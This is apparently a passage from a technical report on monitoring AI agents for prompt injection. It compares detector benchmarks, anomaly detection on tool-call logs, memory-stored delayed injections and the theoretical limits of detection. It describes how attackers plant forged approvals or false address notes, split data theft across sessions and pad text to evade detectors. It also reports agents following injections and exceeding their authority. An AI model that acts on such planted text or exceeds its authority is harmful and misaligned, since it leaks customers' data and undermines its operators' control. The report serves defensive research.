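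Liu also set each threshold with the same harmless results used to test the detector. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, so its detector will probably perform somewhat worse.

### Why a detector does well on one benchmark and badly on another

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text with the same form as its training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The 95.1% in the table comes from the other half, and Liu found none of that half in the training set. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the test text still resembled the training data in form.

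A comparison within τ-bench tests whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard detect it in a different form of text. The planted attacks came from InjecAgent, a collection of 62 malicious instructions. PIGuard's training set includes 53 of them, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Training on the wording therefore showed no benefit, though nine attacks are too few to rule out a small one.

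Horizon-Labs's developers trained their detector on injections inside documents and tool results. Liu searched five of its public training datasets and found no attacks from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent, yet the detector led on both agent benchmarks. Prismor's developers trained theirs on user prompts. It did well on AgentDojo, where the attacks openly tell the model to ignore its instructions, as a user's prompt might, but badly on τ-bench, where the attacks don't.

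PIGuard's main problem is that many harmless results score as high as the attacks it catches. It also reads only 512 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Horizon-Labs, so it could miss an attack near the end of a long result. That limit can't be the main problem, because PIGuard catches 73.1% of AgentDojo attacks at its default threshold.

Some of those high scores come from formatting. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard flagged 6.7% of harmless results instead of 20.0% and caught about as many attacks as before. A company could easily make this change, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

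These comparisons involve detectors that differ in many ways, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training to allow a search. A more controlled experiment, in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, but fell to 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training entirely.

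A separate classifier could tell which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. Since several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, a detector could score well just by recognizing the source. But the gap remained in datasets that contained both. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, also tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and none closed the gap.

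### Attacks that don't look like commands

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks are explicit instructions to the model. The bad support ticket is worded more politely, and an attacker can even avoid making any request of the agent.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested detectors using 4,200 pairs of business emails written by a language model. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a supplier agreement for approval. One version adds that company policy has already authorized the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other adds that an automatic reply from the assistant would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant, and neither contains phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so a detector can't separate them by vocabulary alone.

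The researchers tested whether two of Meta's detectors gave higher scores to the emails that claimed authority. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had one of 0.59. In Liu's tests, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 had caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms.

The experiment covered only these two detectors, which Meta hadn't trained for this task. A detector trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognize claims of prior approval, but it would then also flag genuine ones, which are common in offices. Whether the assistant should reply also depends on what its user asked for. It should reply if the user asked it to send routine confirmations, but not if the user wanted only a summary of the inbox. A detector that receives only the email can't take the user's request into account. Abdelnabi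 and Bagdasarian extend this point to argue that some attacks will always be indistinguishable from legitimate requests.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of justifying the same harmful action. In one of their 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, and the buyer submits evidence containing text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. They wrote versions of each attack that targeted different beliefs of the agent, and tested them on agents using five language models. They then added a screen from DRIFT, one of the defenses described earlier. The screen is a language model that removes any text in tool results that seems to conflict with the user's request.

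| What the planted text does | Refund example | Attack success without the screen | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a goal | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Invents a rule | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Predicts a consequence | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Limits the options | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
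| Reinterprets a record | The displayed price leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates a fact | The authorized total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, the screen completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that stated a goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that reinterpreted a record or misstated a fact. Rewriting all the attacks to avoid detection didn't change the general pattern, so the difference doesn't seem to come from a few telltale phrases.

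Policy rules did little to reduce successful attacks. With Progent, which limits which tools an agent can call and with what arguments, 15.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without a defense. A refund agent must be allowed to issue refunds, and the rules rarely caught a wrong amount.

In the bad support ticket, the request to send other customers' records is probably the easiest part to detect. An attacker could instead write only that the contact address for an account has changed. That statement contains no instruction, but an agent that believed it might send the next order history to the attacker.

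### Giving the detector the user's request

Showing the detector the user's request could help it recognize when a tool result contains instructions that would change the task, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Each of Liu's two judges received the user's request and one tool result, and answered whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the model's probability of answering "yes", relative to "no". At a 1% false-positive rate, the judge based on Qwen2.5 caught 57.4% of the AgentDojo attacks and 54.3% of the τ-bench attacks. The Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%, respectively. These are good results for models without special training, but Horizon-Labs, a far smaller model, did better without seeing the request.

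The judges' weaknesses are partly due to the question they were asked. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of the attacks that inserted malicious code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu's prompt asked about unrequested actions and tasks. A judge given a broader question might have caught more of the attacks that changed the answer, but probably with more false alarms. Both judges are also small models by current standards.

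Sheltron was the only one of the 15 detectors that could accept the request, and it mostly performed worse when given it. Its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the share of harmless τ-bench results it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so these results may only show that a detector must be trained to use the request.

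*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to compare a tool result with the user's request. A tool result can contain a welcome instruction, such as when a writing assistant's grammar tool advises simplifying long sentences. The detector therefore sorts tool results into those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that fit it, and those without instructions. It decides based on how strongly a language model's attention mechanism connects each part of the tool result to each part of the user's request.

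On Jia and colleagues' own benchmark, the better version of AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of indirect injections and flagged almost no harmless results. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100%, depending on the subject area. Much of this gap may come from AlignSentinel's training on data similar to the test examples, since GPT-4o wrote both. When the researchers trained an existing type of classifier on the same data, it missed no injections in five of the eight subject areas and at most 17% in the others. AlignSentinel was also nearly perfect on tool-use examples from another team's benchmark, which is better evidence that the method itself works.

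The user's request helps a detector most when it is specific. An email saying that the assistant may reply conflicts with "summarize my inbox", and a detector could learn to notice the conflict. "Resolve open tickets" covers both the bad ticket and the accountant's request, so it wouldn't help a detector tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether the source of a claim has the authority to decide the matter. This resembles AIRGuard's test of authority, and the monitor would again need to know whose records the agent had looked up.

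### Injections from real web pages

Researchers wrote nearly all of the attacks described so far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, collected most of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* from web pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Their benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the pairs use an injection from a live website. The pages in each pair differ only in the injection, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of sites.

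Agents read web pages in different forms, so the benchmark includes each page as HTML, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. The researchers tested 16 general-purpose and specialized models on the three text forms and also trained their own small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard. The detection rates in the table are calculated from other figures in the paper.

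| Model | Harmless pages flagged, range across three text forms | Attacks caught on HTML pages, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35–7.40% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.82–15.10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.13–21.21% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.77–4.84% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.92–71.10% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.41–6.45% | 11% |

Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, flags about one harmless page in seven. Another prompt or a stricter threshold might help, but a larger model doesn't automatically prevent false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard does better and costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. But its training pages came from the same collection as its test pages, so its score has the same weakness as PIGuard's on BIPIA.

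Results also depend on whether the detector reads the page as HTML, Markdown or a screenshot. BrowseSafe-Guard flags 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML but 7.40% in Markdown. The models' average detection rate for "ignore previous instructions" attacks was about 4 percentage points lower in Markdown than in HTML, but for some less direct kinds of attack it was 14 to 16 points lower. GPT-5.4 nano did reasonably well on text and poorly on screenshots. A monitor should therefore check the page in the same form that the agent reads.

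The benchmark probably makes detection look easier than it is. The browser's own classifier had already flagged most of the candidate pages, and others matched a list of suspicious phrases. Chen and colleagues then had three large models vote twice on each page and kept only pages with at least four of six votes for an injection. The collection therefore excludes any attack that none of these systems recognized.

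Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to look for one. A model can evidently recognize an attack and still follow it while doing a task, so running a separate detector before the agent reads the page could prevent some of these failures.

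### Attackers who adapt

These detection rates, like most of the results for policy rules, were measured against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defense defeated most of the 12 tested, including several detectors.

Repeatedly revising an injection also works against agents. In Chen and colleagues' tests of seven agents, the benchmark's original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When other models revised each injection up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, success rose to between 31% and 95%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested emails sent to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Basic emails that claimed authority succeeded less than 1% of the time, but revised ones succeeded 96.7% of the time, often by including a forged earlier message from the user. A real attacker may get less feedback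 than these researchers had, but a company that publishes an agent or uses a well-known one can't count on that.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defense, because they are easy to install and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks seem to be common, since about 96% of the injections in the BrowseSafe++ web pages are explicit in style. However, that collection was assembled with the help of detectors, so it probably contains more of the attacks that detectors recognize.

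## Detecting attacks that unfold over many steps or sessions

A detector that reads one tool result at a time can miss an attack whose steps all look harmless. A stateful rule can stop a harmful sequence, but only if someone thought to forbid it. Anomaly detection learns how an agent normally behaves and flags sessions that depart from that pattern, so it needs neither a suspicious step nor a rule against the sequence. But unusual sessions are often harmless, and it can miss an attack that looks like normal behavior.

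### From past sessions to an alert

A monitor based on anomaly detection works in four steps:

1. It reduces each session to features, such as the mix of tools, the order of the calls, their arguments, the destinations of any data, the number of calls and the cost.
2. It builds a baseline from past sessions. The baseline may describe one agent or all agents with the same role.
3. It gives each new session a score for how far it departs from the baseline.
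4. It raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

Detection methods differ in the behavior they track. *MCPShield* (2026) compares a tool server's recent behavior with an earlier period and looks for signals such as a new web domain, a burst of errors or a newly started process. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) proposes tracking how often an agent acts outside its role. Errico and colleagues also propose recording how agents normally work together, so that a suspiciously coordinated series of calls stands out.

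Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as it does for a text detector. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, leaves the choice to the user.

### Scoring support tickets by their probability

Suppose the support agent has handled 1,000 tickets. After reading the ticket, it made one database query and then sent an email in 720 cases, sent an email without a query in 200, and made two queries before the email in 80.

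A simple baseline counts which call follows which. After reading a ticket, the agent queried the database 800 times out of 1,000. It made 880 queries in all, and followed 800 of them with an email and 80 with another query. The probability of a sequence is the product of these shares, and its score is

score = −log₁₀(probability)

| Calls after reading the ticket | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
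| One query, email | 0.8 × 800/880 ≈ 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Email | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Two queries, email | 0.8 × 80/880 × 800/880 ≈ 0.066 | 1.2 |
| Three queries, email | 0.006 | 2.2 |
| Five queries, email | 0.00005 | 4.3 |

A threshold of 2 would have flagged none of the past tickets. It would catch an attack in which the agent looked up five customers one at a time, a sequence with a probability of about 1 in 20,000. It would also flag a harmless ticket from a customer with three accounts. Raising the threshold to 3 would avoid that false alarm but miss the theft of three customers' records.

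This monitor misses the bad ticket described earlier. The agent asked for all five customers in a single query, so its calls follow the most common sequence and score 0.1. To catch it, the monitor would also have to check the arguments of each call. If nearly every past query contained one customer number, a query with five would stand out.

An attacker could respond by sending five tickets that each ask for one customer's records. Each session would look normal in its sequence of steps and its number of customers. Only a monitor that counted across sessions could detect that five customers' records had gone to the same address, and the attacker could avoid that by using five addresses.

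### Experiments on recorded sessions

Researchers have tested several ways to find attacks in the record of an agent's tool calls. Most of the detection rates below come from benchmarks, and none comes from a random sample of production traffic.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks or anomalies caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3% |
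| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing agent | 93.3% | About 7% |
| Zavrak's graph network | RAS-Eval | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Zavrak's graph network | ATBench | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' sequence model | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| Uber's ADR | ADR-Bench | 66.7% | 0% |

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to the support-ticket example, which learns only from normal sessions. It uses a gateway's logs to work out which tools the agent calls in a fixed order and which it can call in either order. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each step normally happens. For instance, a clinic agent might refer patients with knee or arm pain to orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a session if the tools appear in an order it hasn't seen, or if the order is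 familiar but the conditions don't fit, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each of two agents. They report precision, the share of flagged sessions that were abnormal, rather than false-positive rates. The rates in the table are calculated from their results on the assumption that half the test sessions were normal, which fits their reported accuracy. Performance depended heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the clinic agent's normal sessions. Both agents also follow a fairly fixed workflow, so departures are easier to notice than they would be for an agent with open-ended tasks.

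Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers staged the attacks. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, including one in which text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test, so it doesn't show how many alerts the company would have to review.

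*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the content of tool calls to detect attacks. Unlike TraceAegis, its detectors learned from attacks as well as normal sessions. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector given only the tool names, a fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response had an AUROC of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised AUROC to 0.917. An ordinary decision-tree method did better still with the same text, catching 92.7% of attacks and flagging 7.1% of harmless sessions.

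The detector without the text seemed much better, with an AUROC of 0.898, when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data. Zavrak suggests that the detector had learned which tools go with which task rather than what an attack looks like. A company would see the lower figure once its agents took on new tasks.

Even with the text, the graph network caught only 36.8% of the 57 test attacks that changed only a call's arguments. The five customer numbers in the support agent's query are a small change of that kind, though the ticket would give the detector a second clue. RAS-Eval may also be too easy a test. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognize that model's writing.

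### Good scores on one benchmark only

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of such detectors, including the two above. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than a company would expect to see. Only one evaluation included attackers who adapted to the detector.

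They then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions from five fields, including banking and email. The logistic regression in the table had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious, so its usefulness would depend greatly on how often a company's normal work looks suspicious.

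When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, all performed about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.74 to 0.996, so the sessions contained usable evidence, but it differed from what the original detectors had been trained to detect.

One reason is that the benchmarks contain accidental clues. A detector that read the full text of AgentDrift sessions was almost perfect, but the text "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones, presumably because of the templates that generated them. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in nearly all the attacked sessions and none of the harmless ones.

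Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor did better on AgentDojo because it doesn't rely on learned examples of this kind. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, but at its standard setting it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions while catching 90% of hijacked ones. Like other checks against the user's request, it would help little when the request is as broad as "resolve open tickets".

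### What Uber's production figures can show

The best evidence from real use comes from a system that Li and colleagues built at Uber, which by the time of their paper monitored more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones, with access to the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies. The system doesn't learn a baseline of normal behavior.

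On Li and colleagues' benchmark, whose tasks average 28.5 tool calls, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Sending every session to the second model raised the detection rate from 67% to about 80%, but it produced two false alarms and cost 29% more. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 of the attacks and flagged at least 30 harmless tasks.

In production, analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false positives. Another 17% were real but not malicious and mostly came from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were true positives, most often exposed passwords or keys.

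These figures cover only alerts, not all harmless sessions, so they don't give a false-positive rate. They also leave out attacks that the system missed. They do show that a clean benchmark result may not hold in production. As with the text detector that flagged none of 339 results, 260 tasks without a false alarm can't rule out a 1% false-positive rate, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day at Uber. Li and colleagues attribute most of the production false positives to complicated harmless work, such as analyzing a large codebase.

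### Variation and changing baselines

An agent can vary its behavior even when nothing around it has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) attributes differences between runs of the same prompt to random sampling and to the systems that serve the model. For a clinic patient with two complaints, TraceAegis's test agent might consult orthopedics first in one run and psychiatry first in another. A baseline that accepted only one order would flag the other, but accepting many orders gives an attacker more ways to act without being flagged.

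New tools cause more false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in their test sessions, so that every tool looked new, the logistic regression flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions instead of 19.2%, and the sequence model flagged 73.7% instead of 4.5%. The sequence model's rate rose largely because its training data contained no unknown tools. When the researchers replaced some of the tool names in that data with "unknown", the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, though hiding the names still made the model worse at telling attacks from harmless sessions.

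A new language model can invalidate a baseline even if the tools stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent whenever its model changes and replacing the baseline before the agent resumes. This would prevent a monitor from comparing the new model's behavior with the old model's baseline, but it would also close the support desk during each update. A company could instead keep the old model running while it tests the new one, if the provider still offers both.

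The training period has to be free of attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for detecting ordinary intrusions, relies on such a period and suggests generating clean records in a sandbox when a company can't trust its past ones. A successful attack in the training data is a greater risk with TraceAegis, because new sessions can add to what it treats as normal tool use but never remove anything. It could go on treating the same attack sequence as normal.

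### Attacks that stay close to normal work

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent may remain available and keep producing plausible routine output. The harmful steps may also be scattered. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes agents that leave their task, return to it for a few steps and then leave it again. A monitor that averages over a whole session could dilute the harmful steps, and one that examines only the latest few steps could miss their connection to earlier ones.

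An attacker may be able to directly influence the features a detector uses. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied partly on the length of tool results, which an attacker can increase by adding text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected result, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence model's fell to zero. They didn't test whether the longer injections would still have worked on an agent.

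The timing of these checks limits what they can prevent. TraceAegis, Zavrak's detectors and those of Abbasi and colleagues were all tested on records of completed work, and Uber's sensor collects records once an hour. An alert on the support agent would probably arrive after the email was sent.

Monitors also divide their records into days or sessions, and longer attacks span more than one. ProvAgent investigates each day's alerts separately, so it can treat one long intrusion as several unrelated incidents. Most of the agent detectors examine one session at a time, which makes an instruction stored in one session and used in another especially hard to find.

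### Instructions stored for later

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Others search a database of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In both cases, text can influence an agent long after someone wrote it.

Huang and colleagues call the deliberate use of this delay logic-layer prompt control injection (LPCI). They divide an attack into four phases: the attacker gets an instruction into the system, the system stores it, a later event brings it back into use, and the agent acts on it. The event could be a keyword, a date, a user's role or the output of a tool.

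Suppose that in March an attacker files a ticket saying that a business customer's order histories should now go to a new address, and the support agent saves this as a note. When the real customer files a ticket in May asking for an order history, the agent finds the note and emails the records to the attacker. The May ticket contains nothing suspicious, so a detector that examined only that ticket would have no reason to flag it. The agent may also trust the note more than a stranger's message because the note comes from its own memory.

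The attacker must be able to write to the store. Dehghantanha lists writable memory and the ability to change the document collection as the usual preconditions. A company can therefore reduce the risk by restricting which outside text an agent may save.

### What counted as success in the LPCI tests

By June 2025, Huang and colleagues had run about 1,700 tests on five language models. They tried instructions in stored text and documents, misleading tools, and false claims about a user's role. Many of the instructions were encoded or had a delayed trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the model processed the instruction and carried out its logic, but not if it refused or gave an ambiguous reply.

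The share of successful tests ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini had only 96 tests and the others had at least 400 each. The paper's overall figure of 43% is the average of the five models' rates. Counting every test equally gives 38% (646 of 1,701).

*LAAF* (Atta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for malicious instructions that a model will follow. The program divides an attack into six stages and tries up to 100 messages at each one. A stage counts as broken once one reply matches a pattern that indicates compliance, such as a statement that the model will carry out the action. On average, the program broke 84% of the stages across five models and three runs.

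Most individual messages failed, so that figure should not be read as the share of attacks that succeed. In the main run, the program needed 903 attempts to break 25 of 30 stages, or about 36 for each stage broken. Results also varied between runs; for example, the program broke between three and five of GPT-4o mini's six stages. The results still show a weakness, because a patient attacker can make many attempts.

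Atta and colleagues also state that they didn't test a working memory or retrieval system, so the tests left out the storage that defines LPCI. They sent messages directly to the models and used standing instructions to imitate an agent with memory or documents. A reply saying that the model would send an email could count as a successful attack even if the model sent nothing. The models, which included Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, were also old by March 2026.

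Both studies describe attacks by researchers, not criminals, and neither tested a monitoring product. Huang and colleagues report getting the chatbot service Poe to follow an invoice-approval instruction planted in an earlier session, and getting xAI's Grok to follow one from a poisoned document. They also cite a 2024 demonstration of spyware planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory.

Li and colleagues came closer to a test of monitoring when they recreated an attack called Agent Flayer. A malicious email automatically created a ticket with hidden instructions, and a coding agent that later read the ticket collected passwords and sent them out. Uber's in-house system flagged the injected text, the password access and the outgoing data. This was one staged attack, and the stolen passwords were an obvious sign of harm.

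### Connecting a stored text to a later action

To trace May's email back to March's ticket, an investigator needs records of three events:

| Event | What the record needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the note | Entry number, text, time, who saved it and where the text came from | Entry 412, saved by the support agent from a stranger's ticket in March |
| The agent retrieves the note | Time, session, and the numbers of all entries added to the prompt | Entry 412, loaded in May while the agent handled the real customer's ticket |
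| The agent calls a tool | Time, session, tool and arguments | An email with the order history, sent to the address in entry 412 |

Because the entry number links the first two records and the session links the last two, an investigator who suspects entry 412 can find every session that loaded it and every later call in those sessions.

The source of the text is the easiest detail to lose. If the log records only that the support agent wrote the note, investigators can't trace the text beyond the company's own software. The agent may also combine several tickets into one summary, so an entry may need to list more than one source.

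Errico and colleagues recommend logging prompts, reasoning, tool calls, responses, times and session identifiers. Uber's sensor collects most of this, but Li and colleagues don't list the origin of memory entries among its records. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, which matters because an agent may act on an instruction weeks after receiving it. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of the March ticket by May.

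These records show that the agent read the note before it sent the email, but they don't show that the note caused the email, because the prompt may have contained ten other entries. An investigator could replay the session with simulated tools and without entry 412 to see whether the agent still chose the same address. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes a similar test for failed tasks, in which a step is at fault if correcting it would have made the task succeed. Because agents vary from run to run, the investigator would have to replay the session several times both with and without the entry.

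### Protecting the memory

Huang and colleagues propose storing memory as a chain in which each entry includes its author, its time and a fingerprint of the entry before it. A common way to compute the fingerprints is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, authorᵢ, timeᵢ, textᵢ)

where H is a function whose output changes if any of its inputs change. If someone later edits entry 412, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 413. An intruder who could rewrite every later entry could repair the chain, so the company should also keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

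This would expose tampering with the memory, but it wouldn't stop the attack on the support agent, because nobody altered the note after the agent saved it in March. The note would pass the chain's check even though the address in it was false.

Huang and colleagues would use the author field to prevent a user's text from passing as a system instruction. For the support agent, the field would have to name the customer who wrote the ticket, not the agent that saved the note. The monitor could then treat the note as a stranger's claim and give it no more authority in May than in March.

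They also suggest scanning documents before they enter the database and checking memory again when the agent retrieves it. These scans rely on the same kinds of detectors that miss polite or factual injections, but a company can run them more slowly than checks on live traffic and can rescan the whole store when a better detector appears. Digital signatures on documents would reveal a swapped file, but not a malicious sentence that was already there when someone signed the file.

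Huang and colleagues report an "effective block rate" of 84.94% for their proposed defenses, which matches to two decimal places the share of tests that ChatGPT blocked on its own. The paper describes no separate experiment with the defenses, so the number is poor evidence that they work.

For the support agent, the stateful rule described earlier would be more reliable than any of these memory checks, because it applies whether the address came from that day's ticket or from a note saved two months before.

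## What theory says about perfect detection

A false note about a customer's new address can read exactly like a true one, so a monitor that sees only the note can't tell them apart, however good its detector is. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 try to prove limits of this kind. None of them studied an AI XDR product, so their relevance depends on whether a real product meets their assumptions.

### A claimed approval

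Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. A company's agent that handles refunds should pay if the department head did approve this one and refuse if the sender invented the approval, but the email reads the same in both cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor but not the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which they apply to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures.

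| Parameter | What it specifies | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The employee named in the email |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The company, which pays |
| Information type | What the agent would disclose or do | Pay a refund |
| Transmission principle | The condition that makes the action acceptable | The department head's approval |

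An attacker supplies a false value for one of these parameters. For example, they might forge a name to falsify the sender, or invent an approval to falsify the transmission principle. Even "ignore previous instructions" fits this pattern, because the attacker is claiming authority they don't have.

An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and argue that the action is justified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. This is a good reason if the client exists. In their tests, emails meant to use only such arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. That figure probably overstates the effect of argument alone, since the model writing the emails sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

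### When both cases look the same

The proof is short. Let *o* be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including the email, its memory, its tools' outputs and the results of any checks. A policy π gives the probability π(*o*) that the agent carries out the action. If a real approval and an invented one produce the same *o*, the policy must give both the same probability *p*. The agent fails in the attack with probability *p*, by paying, and in the legitimate case with probability 1 − *p*, by refusing:

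p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same information is always wrong in one of the two cases. The same proof applies to a monitor that allows or blocks the agent's actions, where *o* now stands for the monitor's records.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 refund emails that look alike and cite an approval, and 10 of the approvals are false. Paying a refund on a false approval costs the company $2,000, and refusing a legitimate one costs $15 in staff time.

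| Probability of paying | False refunds paid | Genuine refunds refused | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99 | $19,485 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 | $17,425 |
| 0 | 0 | 990 | $14,850 |

With these costs, the company should refuse every request. If a wrong refusal cost $25, it should pay every request instead. The cost is linear in *p*, so deciding at random never costs less than the cheaper of these two policies.

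The theorem is conditional, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out. Whether a particular company will ever face two such cases depends on what the agent can check and what the attacker can control. If the agent can look up approvals in the company's expense system, it can tell real approvals from invented ones, and the theorem no longer applies to them. The theorem also takes the right action as given, so it can't settle a disagreement about who may approve a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

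Agents also make many mistakes that the theorem doesn't explain. In one experiment, each of 100 email threads contained one request that the agent's user had authorized and one unauthorized request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never when the user had also said that outside messages needed sign-off. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its authority when it knew only the general scope of its job, and 7.0% when it could also see earlier requests that were within that scope. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Neither experiment involved an attacker, and a company could cheaply give its agents this kind of information.

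### When the cases look slightly different

Real and invented approvals usually leave somewhat different records. Let P be the distribution of records in legitimate cases and Q the distribution in attacks. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

The sum runs over all possible records. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record can occur in both. For any policy,

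share of attacks allowed + share of legitimate requests blocked ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

This is because allowing a record *o* adds Q(*o*) to the first share, while blocking it adds P(*o*) to the second. The best policy chooses the smaller of the two for each possible record, and those smaller values add up to 1 − TV(P, Q).

Suppose the monitor records only where each refund email came from.

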